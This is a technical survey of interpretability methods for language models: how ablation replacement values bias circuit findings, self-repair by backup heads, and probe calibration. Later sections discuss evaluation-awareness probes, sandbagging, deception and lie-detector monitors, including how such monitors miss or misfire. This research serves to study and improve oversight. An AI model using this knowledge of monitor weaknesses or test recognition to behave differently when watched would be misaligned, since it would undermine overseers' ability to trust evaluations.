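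Many researchers also call the counterfactual version "resampling" or "activation patching", so readers may need to check whether the second prompt was chosen to match the first.

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all meet this condition. Counterfactual ablation doesn't, because it takes the replacement from a matched prompt that usually differs by only a few words from the original, so the replacement can still help the model. Adding noise doesn't either, because part of the original value remains.

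Choosing a replacement value independently of the current input removes only the information that distinguishes that input from others. If every prompt in the set is an English sentence that stops just before a name, the component's average output and its output on any other prompt from the set may still carry "English" and "a name comes next". Replacing the output with zero removes this shared information as well.

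Researchers often take a separate average at each token position. This causes a small problem when prompts differ in length, because few prompts reach the later positions. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average is a single sampled value from that prompt.

### A component that outputs +1 or −1

Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the researcher measures the squared error in the model's final output.

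If a component outputs 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and later layers square that value, the final output is always 1. Resampling the component gives an error of 0, which correctly shows that it makes no difference which of the two values the component produces. Mean ablation replaces the value with the average, 0, which squares to 0 and gives an error of 1 on every input. It shows a false effect because it gives the later layers a value that the component never produces.

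If later layers pass the value on unchanged, the component does matter. A resampled value is right half of the time and off by 2 the other half, for an expected squared error of 2. The mean is always off by 1, for an error of 1. Since 0 is the best guess for someone who doesn't know the component's value, 1 is the cost of losing the information. Resampling doubles that cost by supplying wrong information half of the time. The same holds for any component with variance $\sigma^2$ and mean $\mu$ whose value later layers pass on unchanged:

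$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h - h')^2\right] = 2\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(h-\mu)^2\right] = \sigma^2$$

| Replacement | Error if later layers square the value | Error if they pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled value | 0 | 2 |
| Always the opposite value | 0 | 4 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 1 |

Zero and mean ablation give the same numbers here because the average happens to be 0. In the squaring case, the error of 1 correctly measures what happens when the component writes nothing, since the final output falls from 1 to 0. It is a mistake only as a measure of whether the component's variation matters.

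### Optimal ablation

The last row of the table is Li and Janson's own proposal. They begin their argument for it by distinguishing two kinds of damage a replacement can do. *Deletion* removes information the model would have used. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which leads the model to treat the input as a different one or makes its later activations incoherent.

They give the example of a classifier that relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart, and is always certain of its answer. Without information from the component, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which measures how much the component contributed. If the component is instead given its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite and no longer measures that contribution.

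All total ablations delete everything the component could reveal about the input. If two of them give different loss gaps, the difference must therefore come from spoofing, and the smaller gap is the better estimate of deletion. The smallest possible gap comes from a constant. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the replacement is $a$. An independent random replacement $A$ gives

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A\left[g(A)\right] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

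because an average can't be lower than the minimum. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson look for it by gradient descent. They start from the average output on the task and adjust it, one small batch of prompts at a time, to reduce the loss.

They tested this on *indirect object identification*, the standard task in this field. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, one at a time. To make counterfactual prompts, they replaced the names with random ones. The "counterfactual mean" is the component's average output over these prompts.

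| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation gives a loss gap nine times as large as the optimal constant does, and mean ablation gives one three times as large. If the independence argument is right, most of what researchers have measured with the older methods is spoofing. The first column can't establish this by itself, because a method that minimises the gap will always give a smaller one. The second column offers some outside support, because the optimal constants' ranking of the components is the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, which should cause little incoherence since it keeps most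 of the prompt intact.

The mean is the best constant replacement if the later layers are linear and the loss is squared error. Here the optimal constant does three times better than the mean, which suggests that the layers that use these outputs are far from linear.

The choice of replacement also affects where facts seem to be stored. In causal tracing, a researcher adds noise to the tokens that name a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restores the original output of a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Li and Janson repeated this experiment on GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant instead of noise. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7% with the constant and to 12.3% with noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the final token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no group of five attention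 layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore concentrated recovery in fewer layers. This only suggests that it locates facts more accurately, because nobody knows where they are stored.

Optimal ablation can still cause some spoofing if a component always sends a strong, exact signal, because there may be no constant that represents uncertainty between the possible inputs. When many components are replaced at once, the fitted constants could also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping such mechanisms idle would waste the model's capacity.

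Another way to get a neutral value is to train the model to have one. Dropout, which zeroes random parts of a network during training, trains the later layers to treat zero as carrying no information. But dropout changes the model under study, and it pushes the model to spread each function over redundant components, which makes the model harder to interpret.

### Scoring a circuit

The choice of replacement value matters more when researchers replace most of the model at once. They do this to test a *circuit*, a small set of components (or connections between them) that they believe performs a task. They replace everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the original behaviour remains, which they call the circuit's *faithfulness*.

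Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. They then varied the choices for some well-known circuits. The best known is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. Its score compares the logits (the model's raw scores for each token) of the right and wrong names:

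$$\frac{F(x)_{\text{right}} - F(x)_{\text{wrong}}}{M(x)_{\text{right}} - M(x)_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100$$

where $F$ is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced. The researchers who found the circuit had reported a score of 87%. They replaced whole components with averages over prompts that use three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

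Replacing individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores. At the token positions the circuit specifies, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because the original hypothesis was about connections, which makes this version the most direct test of it.

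Resampled values gave lower scores than averages did, although the difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole components. Scores also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. The ±1 example suggests that these may be the same effect. A resampled value is an average over one prompt. If later layers pass the value on unchanged, an average over $n$ independent prompts gives an expected squared error of

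$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

which is $2\sigma^2$ for a single prompt and approaches $\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows. An average over a few prompts still leans towards the particular names in them, and so pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. The original study used about seven prompts per sentence template, which in this simple case leaves the error 14% above its minimum.

Scores for individual test prompts also vary widely around these averages, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. So a circuit with an average score near 87% may describe few individual prompts well. The order of the arithmetic also matters, because dividing the average logit differences gives a lower score than averaging the ratios for each prompt.

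The largest change came from a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced every component with its average, the model scored about 33%, the same as guessing. When they used values from another athlete's prompt instead, the score fell to 0%, whether they kept the circuit intact or replaced everything. They had paired each athlete with one from a different sport, so the replacement values always pointed to a wrong answer.

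In Li and Janson's terms, this was a counterfactual ablation, because the choice of the second prompt depended on the first. It corresponds to the "always the opposite value" row in the ±1 table. Athletes drawn independently would have shared the original's sport about a third of the time, and the score with nothing kept would probably have been close to 33% again. The score of zero is also weak evidence against the original study, which was designed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the full circuit.

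### Whether a precise question settles the choice

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights encode a known program that calculates what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only each token's position. This connection looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but unnecessary under resampling, which preserves it because positions are the same in every prompt.

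Earlier researchers took the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but searched for it using resampled values, and none of their three search methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both the target and the search, and had all three methods search over connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same applies to the indirect-object task. If the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, they recommend replacing components with zeros. If the researcher wants to take that for granted and study only the choice between names, they recommend using averages over the task's prompts.

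One commenter replied that this makes the choice sound more open than it is, because a clear enough question has a correct ablation. For instance, someone who asks how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zeros. The researchers said this was the point they had wanted to make. They also accepted that an average over ordinary web text should work as well as zero for this purpose, since it wouldn't carry the information that a name comes next. A description of a mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it names the dataset used for the average.

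There was more disagreement about averages and resampling. The commenter asked whether anyone would want an average except as a cheap approximation to resampling. The researchers answered that resampling costs no more, and that it biases the model towards one particular wrong output. The commenter then suggested that both are approximations to a third quantity, the model's output averaged over many resampled values:

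$$\mathbb{E}_{X'}\left[M\big(x,\, h(X')\big)\right]$$

Averaging the output and using the optimal constant both give the right error in the two ±1 cases, which is 0 if later layers square the value and 1 if they pass it on. But the two methods can disagree. Suppose the later layers output +1 for any positive value and −1 otherwise. Every constant then produces the wrong output half the time, for an expected error of 2. The averaged output is 0, for an error of 1, which is the error due to losing the information alone.

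A precise question determines the quantity to measure, but sometimes the researcher can't measure it with a single replacement value. They then have to run the model many times on each input, with different replacement values, and average the outputs.

### Causal scrubbing

The strictest use of resampling is *causal scrubbing*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced in 2022. It tests the researcher's explanation of a circuit as well as the list of its components. If the explanation is that one neuron detects even numbers, replacing the neuron's value on one even number with its value on another shouldn't change the output.

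*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method as two conditions. First, any two values that the explanation treats as having the same meaning must be interchangeable. Second, replacing any supposedly irrelevant component with any value it takes on the training data must not harm performance. Replacing a component with its average checks only a weak form of the second condition, because it tries a single value and the condition covers all of them.

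Redwood's researchers objected that using an average can take the model off-distribution in an unprincipled way, can affect measured performance unpredictably, and removes variation that the model might depend on. The squaring example illustrates the first two objections, since the average of +1 and −1 is 0, a value that the later layers never receive.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used averages anyway. They trained small transformers on Python code with almost all weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average value over the training distribution. The quotation-mark circuit needed only 12 nodes (neurons and similar small units) and 9 connections.

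They answer the three objections in turn. Going off-distribution matters only if the circuit depends on the replaced components, and when it does, strange values should usually make the circuit look worse. Unpredictable effects probably add noise and make the circuits look less interpretable on average, and are unlikely to make them look better than they are. To answer the third objection, they removed only the circuit and left everything else running, and performance collapsed.

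The least secure of these claims is that replacing components with their averages rarely makes a circuit look better than it is. In the indirect-object test, the circuit outperformed the full model once the researchers had replaced the other connections. This can happen if some of the replaced parts normally push the model away from the right answer. The reverse test, which replaces the circuit and keeps the rest, doesn't rule out this explanation because it shows only that the circuit is necessary.

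Gao and colleagues also argue that replacing values with their averages reveals more complete circuits than swapping values between matched prompts. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both matched prompts use the same variable name, so swapping values leaves the name intact, and the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it. This is a good argument against matched prompts but not against causal scrubbing, which draws replacements for irrelevant components from the whole training distribution.

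They concede that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, that even the second condition alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation, and that full confidence will eventually require some version of the method. Causal scrubbing also treats each path through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

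Resampling can also produce an abnormal internal state, because each resampled value is normal by itself but is combined with the other components' values for the original input. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine a given neuron's value, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that the model has never produced. They therefore think it is more useful to ask whether a replacement gives the later layers misleading information than whether it is off-distribution.

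Researchers had a similar dispute about model inputs. *Integrated gradients*, a method from 2017, explains a prediction $F(x)$ by moving in a straight line from a baseline input $x_0$ to the real input $x$ and adding up each feature's effect along the way:

$$(x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x_0 + t(x - x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

A feature that equals its baseline value gets no credit, because its attribution is multiplied by the difference between the two. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get no credit even in a picture of a black cat. Researchers replaced input features with zeros, averages, noise or resampled values before they did the same to internal components, and those replacements also produced off-distribution inputs. To address this, some drew the missing feature from its distribution given the other features, and others retrained the model with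 a built-in placeholder. Researchers studying circuits still have to choose a baseline. One widely used search method follows the same straight line from baseline to input, with an altered prompt as the baseline and the original prompt as the input.

### Zeros against averages in recent circuits

Li and Subramani (2026) used that search method and one other to study six tasks and five models. Their conclusions held when they replaced zeros with averages over altered prompts for the same task, and the table shows how closely the results agree. Necessity is their measure of importance from the first section. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points performance on a task drops when they remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's. EAP-IG is the method based on integrated gradients, and RelP is an alternative that also estimates each component's effect from a backward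 pass.

| Circuit | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, averages | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Under both ablations, circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks matter for their tasks but are barely specific to them, while circuits made of single neurons are much more specific. The accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on the search method. The largest differences were in two Llama models, where the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

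The search method mattered much more than the replacement. For heads and MLP blocks, necessity was about five times as high with EAP-IG as with RelP. The circuits the two methods found for the same task also overlapped less than the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

Li and Subramani's method may explain why they found this robustness when Li and Janson found large differences between zero and mean ablation. Li and Subramani measured accuracy, which changes only when the top answer changes. They also compared each circuit with a random set removed in the same way, so damage that zeros do to any part of the network affects both sets and should partly cancel. They tested only zeros and averages, not resampled values or optimal constants.

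### Self-repair

A better replacement value doesn't help if the rest of the model makes up for the loss. Suppose one component writes 1 to the residual stream, and a backup writes 1 only when the first component's contribution is missing. Removing either one leaves the total at 1, and removing both takes it to 0. A researcher who removes components one at a time would therefore give both a score of zero, the same as a component that does nothing.

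When other components compensate for a removed one, researchers call it *self-repair*. A well-documented case is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, where three heads copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads had taken over, and their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

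To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads $S$. With $z_R$ as the model's logits after removing the set $R$, the score for head $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}} \rVert^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}} \rVert^2\right]$$

where the norm gives more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely. A dormant backup scores high because its effect appears only in the first term. An irrelevant head scores about zero, and so does a head that is equally important in both conditions.

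They tested how well this score picks out the eight known backups among 141 heads. Removing heads one at a time gave an AUROC of 0.603, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best method that uses only the intact model achieved 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the main heads gave 0.758, and using the difference between the two conditions gave 0.941.

The result depends on which heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage to the output, the AUROC averaged 0.40. They also used another replacement value to test whether the backup heads they had found compensate for the removal. After removing the main heads, they held each suspected backup at its output in the intact model, so that it couldn't respond to the loss. This reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27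 when they did the same to an equal number of random heads.

The method needs a known set of main heads to start from, and the evidence for it is weaker in other settings. The score agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve further tests on several mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

### When a safety-relevant component looks idle or essential

None of these experiments studies a safety-relevant behaviour, but the same errors could easily affect research that does. If a researcher is looking for the heads that make a model refuse dangerous requests, removing the most important one may barely change the refusal rate, because a backup head takes over. The researcher might then report that the removed head plays no part in refusal, or that no small part of the model controls it. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three heads that do most of the copying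 reduced the preference for the right name by only 11%. The opposite error is also possible. If removing a head stops a harmful behaviour on the test prompts, the researcher may not notice a backup that becomes active on other prompts.

A component can also appear to have no effect because the replacement contains the information the researcher meant to remove. Suppose a head signals that the current prompt is a safety test. If every prompt in the dataset is a safety test, the head's average output carries that signal, and so does its output on any other prompt in the set. Mean and resample ablation would then change nothing. The gap under optimal ablation would also be near zero, because a constant "this is a test" signal would work just as well. To see the head's effect, the researcher would need to replace its output with its average over ordinary prompts, or with zero.

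Zeroing a component carries the opposite risk. If a researcher zeroes a head and the model stops deceiving the user, the head may support deception, or the unusual value may have disrupted the model so badly that it can't carry out any plan. Directional ablation similarly made the recurrent network produce nonsense. Gao and colleagues measured a harmless case in their quotation-mark circuit, where zeroing one attention signal raised the model's training loss by 0.000147, while holding the signal at a suitable constant raised it by only 0.000026. More than 80% of the signal's apparent importance came from losing the constant, and its variation from input to input hardly mattered.

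Resampled values can also make a component look essential if they come from prompts that call for the opposite behaviour. Replacing a head's output on harmful requests with its output on harmless ones might stop refusals because the new value actively signals "harmless", much as the other athletes' prompts pushed the sports score to zero. This would show that the head can influence refusal, but not that refusal would fail if the head's information were missing.

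Researchers can often tell these errors apart by trying more than one replacement. If an effect appears with zeros but disappears with an average over ordinary text, the likely cause is the zero itself or the removal of a constant that the model always needs. Measuring the loss on unrelated text helps detect general damage, and Gong and colleagues did this for each set of heads they removed. If no replacement of a component has an effect, the remaining possibility is a backup, which researchers can look for only by removing components together.

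## Training and calibrating a probe: negative examples and thresholds

Unlike steering and ablation, a probe reads a model's activations without changing them. It still needs a reference point, because a researcher has to decide which activations count as free of the property. The researcher decides this twice, first when choosing the negative examples used to train the probe and again when choosing the ordinary text used to set its alarm threshold.

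### What the reference point can and can't change

A linear probe with direction $w$ and reference point $x_0$ gives an activation the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot (x - x_0) = w \cdot x - w \cdot x_0$$

The probe's constant $b$ from the first section is therefore $-w \cdot x_0$. As that section explained, moving the reference point leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. It therefore can't change the AUROC either, which depends only on how random positive examples $x_+$ rank against random negative ones $x_-$:

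$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_+) > s(x_-)\big)$$

But a monitor has to flag text above some threshold $t$. The condition $s(x) > t$ is the same as $w \cdot x > t + w \cdot x_0$, so moving the reference point $x_0$ is equivalent to moving the threshold. This does no harm if the researcher then resets the threshold, but keeping it fixed causes problems when the text changes.

Suppose a lie detector's scores on ordinary responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lies score 3 on average, with the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of ordinary responses and 75% of lies. The table shows how these rates change if all the text in deployment, honest or not, scores one unit lower or higher than the text used to set the threshold.

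| Text in use | False alarms | Lies detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit lower | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Same as calibration text | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| One unit higher | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |

With a million ordinary responses a day, the monitor in the last row would raise 92,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The first row may be worse, because a monitor that rarely raises an alarm seems to be working well.

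Real shifts can be smaller than this and still change how many messages a threshold flags, even between two collections of ordinary chat. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flag 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection with more English and many redacted names. Under the normal model, this corresponds to a shift of 0.27 to 0.53 standard deviations. The same model predicts that a threshold flagging 1% of LMSYS would flag 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat, which matches the measured range.

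### Evaluation awareness or benchmark format

Changing the threshold won't fix a probe that has learned the wrong property. A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which may not be the property the researcher meant to detect. This can matter a great deal, as with probes for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

The usual positive examples are benchmark questions, and the usual negative examples are real users' messages. The two sets differ in layout as well as purpose, since benchmarks tend to use rigid templates such as multiple choice. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated layout from purpose by rewriting real users' messages as benchmark-style questions. The probes read Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation at the last token of each prompt. The table gives the percentage of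 prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe tracks format almost perfectly. Devbunova matched the two training groups for length, so length doesn't explain this. Formal language doesn't explain it either, because rewriting users' messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

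Simple geometry shows why the result is so lopsided. Suppose that being a test shifts activations by a vector $c$, that benchmark format shifts them by $f$, and that the two are at right angles. A difference in means between benchmark questions and users' messages gives $w = c + f$. If $x_0$ is the midpoint between the two groups, a user's message in benchmark format scores

$$w \cdot (x - x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert f \rVert^2 - \lVert c \rVert^2\right)$$

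and a test in casual format scores the negative of this. The longer vector therefore decides both mixed cases. Training on all four groups with the right labels removes the problem, because $f$ then appears equally often on both sides and cancels.

The second probe's success is less certain than the table suggests. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources that trained it, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. The casual tests are also weak examples of tests, because they are opening lines of everyday dialogues and little in them would lead a model to classify them as tests.

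#### A direction with an AUROC of 0.99

In June 2026, an independent researcher posted a follow-up on an online forum, using the same model and stricter pairs. Each question appeared in both benchmark and natural formats, with a short phrase marking it as a test or as real use. The persona and tone stayed fixed within each pair. The direction was the difference in mean activations between the test and real-use framings. At layer 24, it separated them with an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out questions.

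But those questions used the same marker phrases as the training data. With new phrases in matched formats, the AUROC at layer 24 fell to 0.635, no better than the roughly 0.64 reached by controls such as random directions, prompt length and format alone. Earlier layers scored much higher, with 0.910 at layer 8 and 0.898 at layer 12. The researcher's main reported figure for new phrases was about 0.81. So the model seems to represent the framing, but the probe at the layer with the near-perfect score had mostly learned the wording of the markers.

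The researcher also tested whether the direction predicts *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The model answered questions under an honest prompt and under a prompt to sandbag. A question counted as sandbagged if the model got it right under the honest prompt and wrong under the sandbagging prompt. On 153 usable questions, the direction's AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.55 at every layer, which is about chance. Steering with the direction had no clear effect on sandbagging.

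This is weak evidence that evaluation awareness and sandbagging are unrelated. The prompt told the model to sandbag, so the model didn't need to work out that it was being tested. The labels were also close to arbitrary, so even a good detector couldn't score well against them. A second way of identifying sandbagged questions, which adds small random noise to the weights and looks for recovered accuracy, agreed with the first on only 54% of them.

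#### Other negative examples

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes from six datasets for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each probe, they picked the layer with the highest AUROC on one benchmark of testing and deployment prompts. These AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, but the highest may be inflated because that probe was trained on data from the same benchmark. For their later experiments they chose a probe trained on other data, with an AUROC of 0.816. The AUROC was 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. These controls rule out some shortcuts, but not the benchmark layout that confounded Devbunova's first probe.

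The example training pair also has an odd reference. Both halves ask the model whether it knows it is being evaluated, but one ends with the letter for "Yes" and the other with the letter for "No". The contexts are otherwise the same, so the subtraction removes most of what the model represents about them. What remains may be closer to agreeing that a test is happening than to recognising it. The probe still generalised fairly well, so agreement and recognition may be related.

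Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the testing and deployment prompts, then used it for every other dataset. At that threshold, the probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four deception datasets as tests, and the researchers conclude that these evaluations probably look artificial to the model. They may be right, but some of the datasets contain scripted conversations, and anything that shifts the probe's scores on such text would also produce high percentages. Long scripted conversations that aren't tests would be a useful control. Devbunova's probes, trained with different negative examples on a smaller model, classified none of the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks as tests.

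More closely matched pairs avoid some of these problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs that match in task, style and length and differ only in framing. But some of the test framings explicitly mention a benchmark, and a probe that detects those mentions may miss cases where a model infers from subtler clues that it is being tested.

A model may behave differently once it recognises a test, in which case one contrast captures both the recognition and the behaviour. To separate the two, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the direction into "context probes" for recognising the situation and "behavior probes" for choosing an action.

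### Correct answers and favoured answers

Probes for truth usually contrast correct answers with wrong ones. A competent model usually favours the correct answer, so this contrast also separates answers the model is likely to give from unlikely ones. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such probes track correctness or how likely the model is to give an answer. They define an answer's *basin mass* as the total probability of all continuations that lead to it. For multiple-choice questions, they estimate it from the model's preferences among the option letters, averaged over different orderings of the options.

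One experiment compared two sets of probes trained with the same labels, correct and wrong. One set was trained on questions where the model strongly favoured the correct answer, and the other on questions where it strongly favoured a wrong one. Each probe then chose answers to the same new questions about science, social bias and safety. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the first kind of probe chose the correct answer more often than a simple baseline, which picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. The second kind did worse than the baseline.

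To see why, split the average correct-minus-wrong difference into a part $\tau$ that tracks correctness and a part $m$ that tracks the model's preference. If $\bar g$ is the average amount by which the model favours the correct answer, then

$$v = \tau + \bar g\, m$$

When the model favours wrong answers, $\bar g$ is negative and the preference part reverses direction. Yu and colleagues found that the two kinds of training data gave vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection, so the preference part seems to dominate. But such projections show only the largest differences, so a smaller $\tau$ might not appear in them. If the preference gaps in the two datasets are equal and opposite, the average of the two vectors is exactly $\tau$, so computing that average would show how large $\tau$ is.

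Probes can do well without any correct answers in training. Yu and colleagues trained some probes on pairs of wrong answers, using the one the model preferred as the positive example. On science questions, these probes chose the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for the baseline. The baseline is weak because it scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The steering results fit the same pattern. A fixed steering vector built to favour correct answers helped them most when the model already preferred them. Otherwise, it helped the wrong answer more.

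The effect was smaller when the model reasoned before answering. On 188 grade-school maths test questions, a probe trained where the most common answer was correct picked a correct solution for 78.7%. A probe trained where the most common answer was wrong did so for 70.7%, a difference of 15 questions.

Yu and colleagues conclude that these probes track the model's distribution over answers rather than correctness itself. This is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether the probes track what the model *believes*. If the model strongly favours a wrong answer to a science question, it probably believes that answer, so a probe for belief would also rank it above the correct one.

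A model that intends to lie prefers an answer it knows to be false. A probe that tracks preference rather than belief would give that answer a high truth score, and testing the probe only on honest answers would not reveal this error. Training pairs for a lie detector should therefore include cases where the model has a reason to give an answer it knows is wrong.

### Separate means for "yes" and "no"

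An older method tried to find truth without using any labels. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), introduced by Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, takes questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and records activations with "Yes" as the answer and again with "No". These differ in which answer is true, but also in the answer word, which is easier for a probe to find. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues gave each group its own reference point:

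$$\tilde x_i^+ = x_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde x_i^- = x_i^- - \mu^-$$

Burns and colleagues then looked for a direction that gives the two halves of each pair probabilities that add up to 1 and aren't both close to 50%. Across five models, this method, CCS, answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When a misleading prompt reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, CCS was unaffected. CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means true, so they reported the better of the two labellings.

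Subtracting the two means removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No", and this can remove some of the truth as well. Suppose each pair differs by $d + t_i \tau$, where $d$ is the effect of the answer word and $t_i$ is $+1$ if "Yes" is true and $-1$ if "No" is. If "Yes" is true for a share $q$ of the questions, subtraction leaves

$$\left[t_i - (2q - 1)\right]\tau$$

With balanced questions, pairs where "Yes" is true end up at $+1$ and pairs where "No" is true end up at $-1$. If "Yes" is true 90% of the time, they end up at $+0.2$ and $-1.8$. The gap is the same, but most pairs now lie close to zero, where a little noise reverses the answer. If "Yes" is always true, every pair ends up at zero. Burns and colleagues balanced their questions, but someone applying the method to a model's real output couldn't be sure of the balance without already knowing which answers are true.

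The more serious criticism is that other properties besides truth remain after subtraction. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe fits it and satisfies the CCS objective perfectly. They also showed that CCS can learn such properties instead of truth in practice. When they randomly added "Banana" to half of their movie-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the probes learned the stated opinion of a character called Alice instead of the sentiment of the review.

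"Banana" still affects the difference between the two halves of a pair, even though it appears in both. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features. The difference between the two answers is then $d_B$ in prompts with "Banana" and $d_S$ in prompts with "Shed". Subtracting a single average over all the pairs leaves $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}(d_B - d_S)$, and the sign reveals which word the prompt contained.

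To fix this, Laurito and colleagues change the reference point. They group similar pairs automatically and normalise each group separately, which removes both $d_B$ and $d_S$. With distracting words present, this raised the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. They acknowledge that the method doesn't help distinguish the model's knowledge from what a simulated character would say.

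Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a reason that CCS picks up distractors. The part of its objective that discourages probabilities near 50% also favours directions along which activations vary a lot. The choice of which mean to subtract determines which of these directions remain, and CCS then tends to find one with large variance, whether or not it is related to truth.

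### Deception probes and ordinary chat

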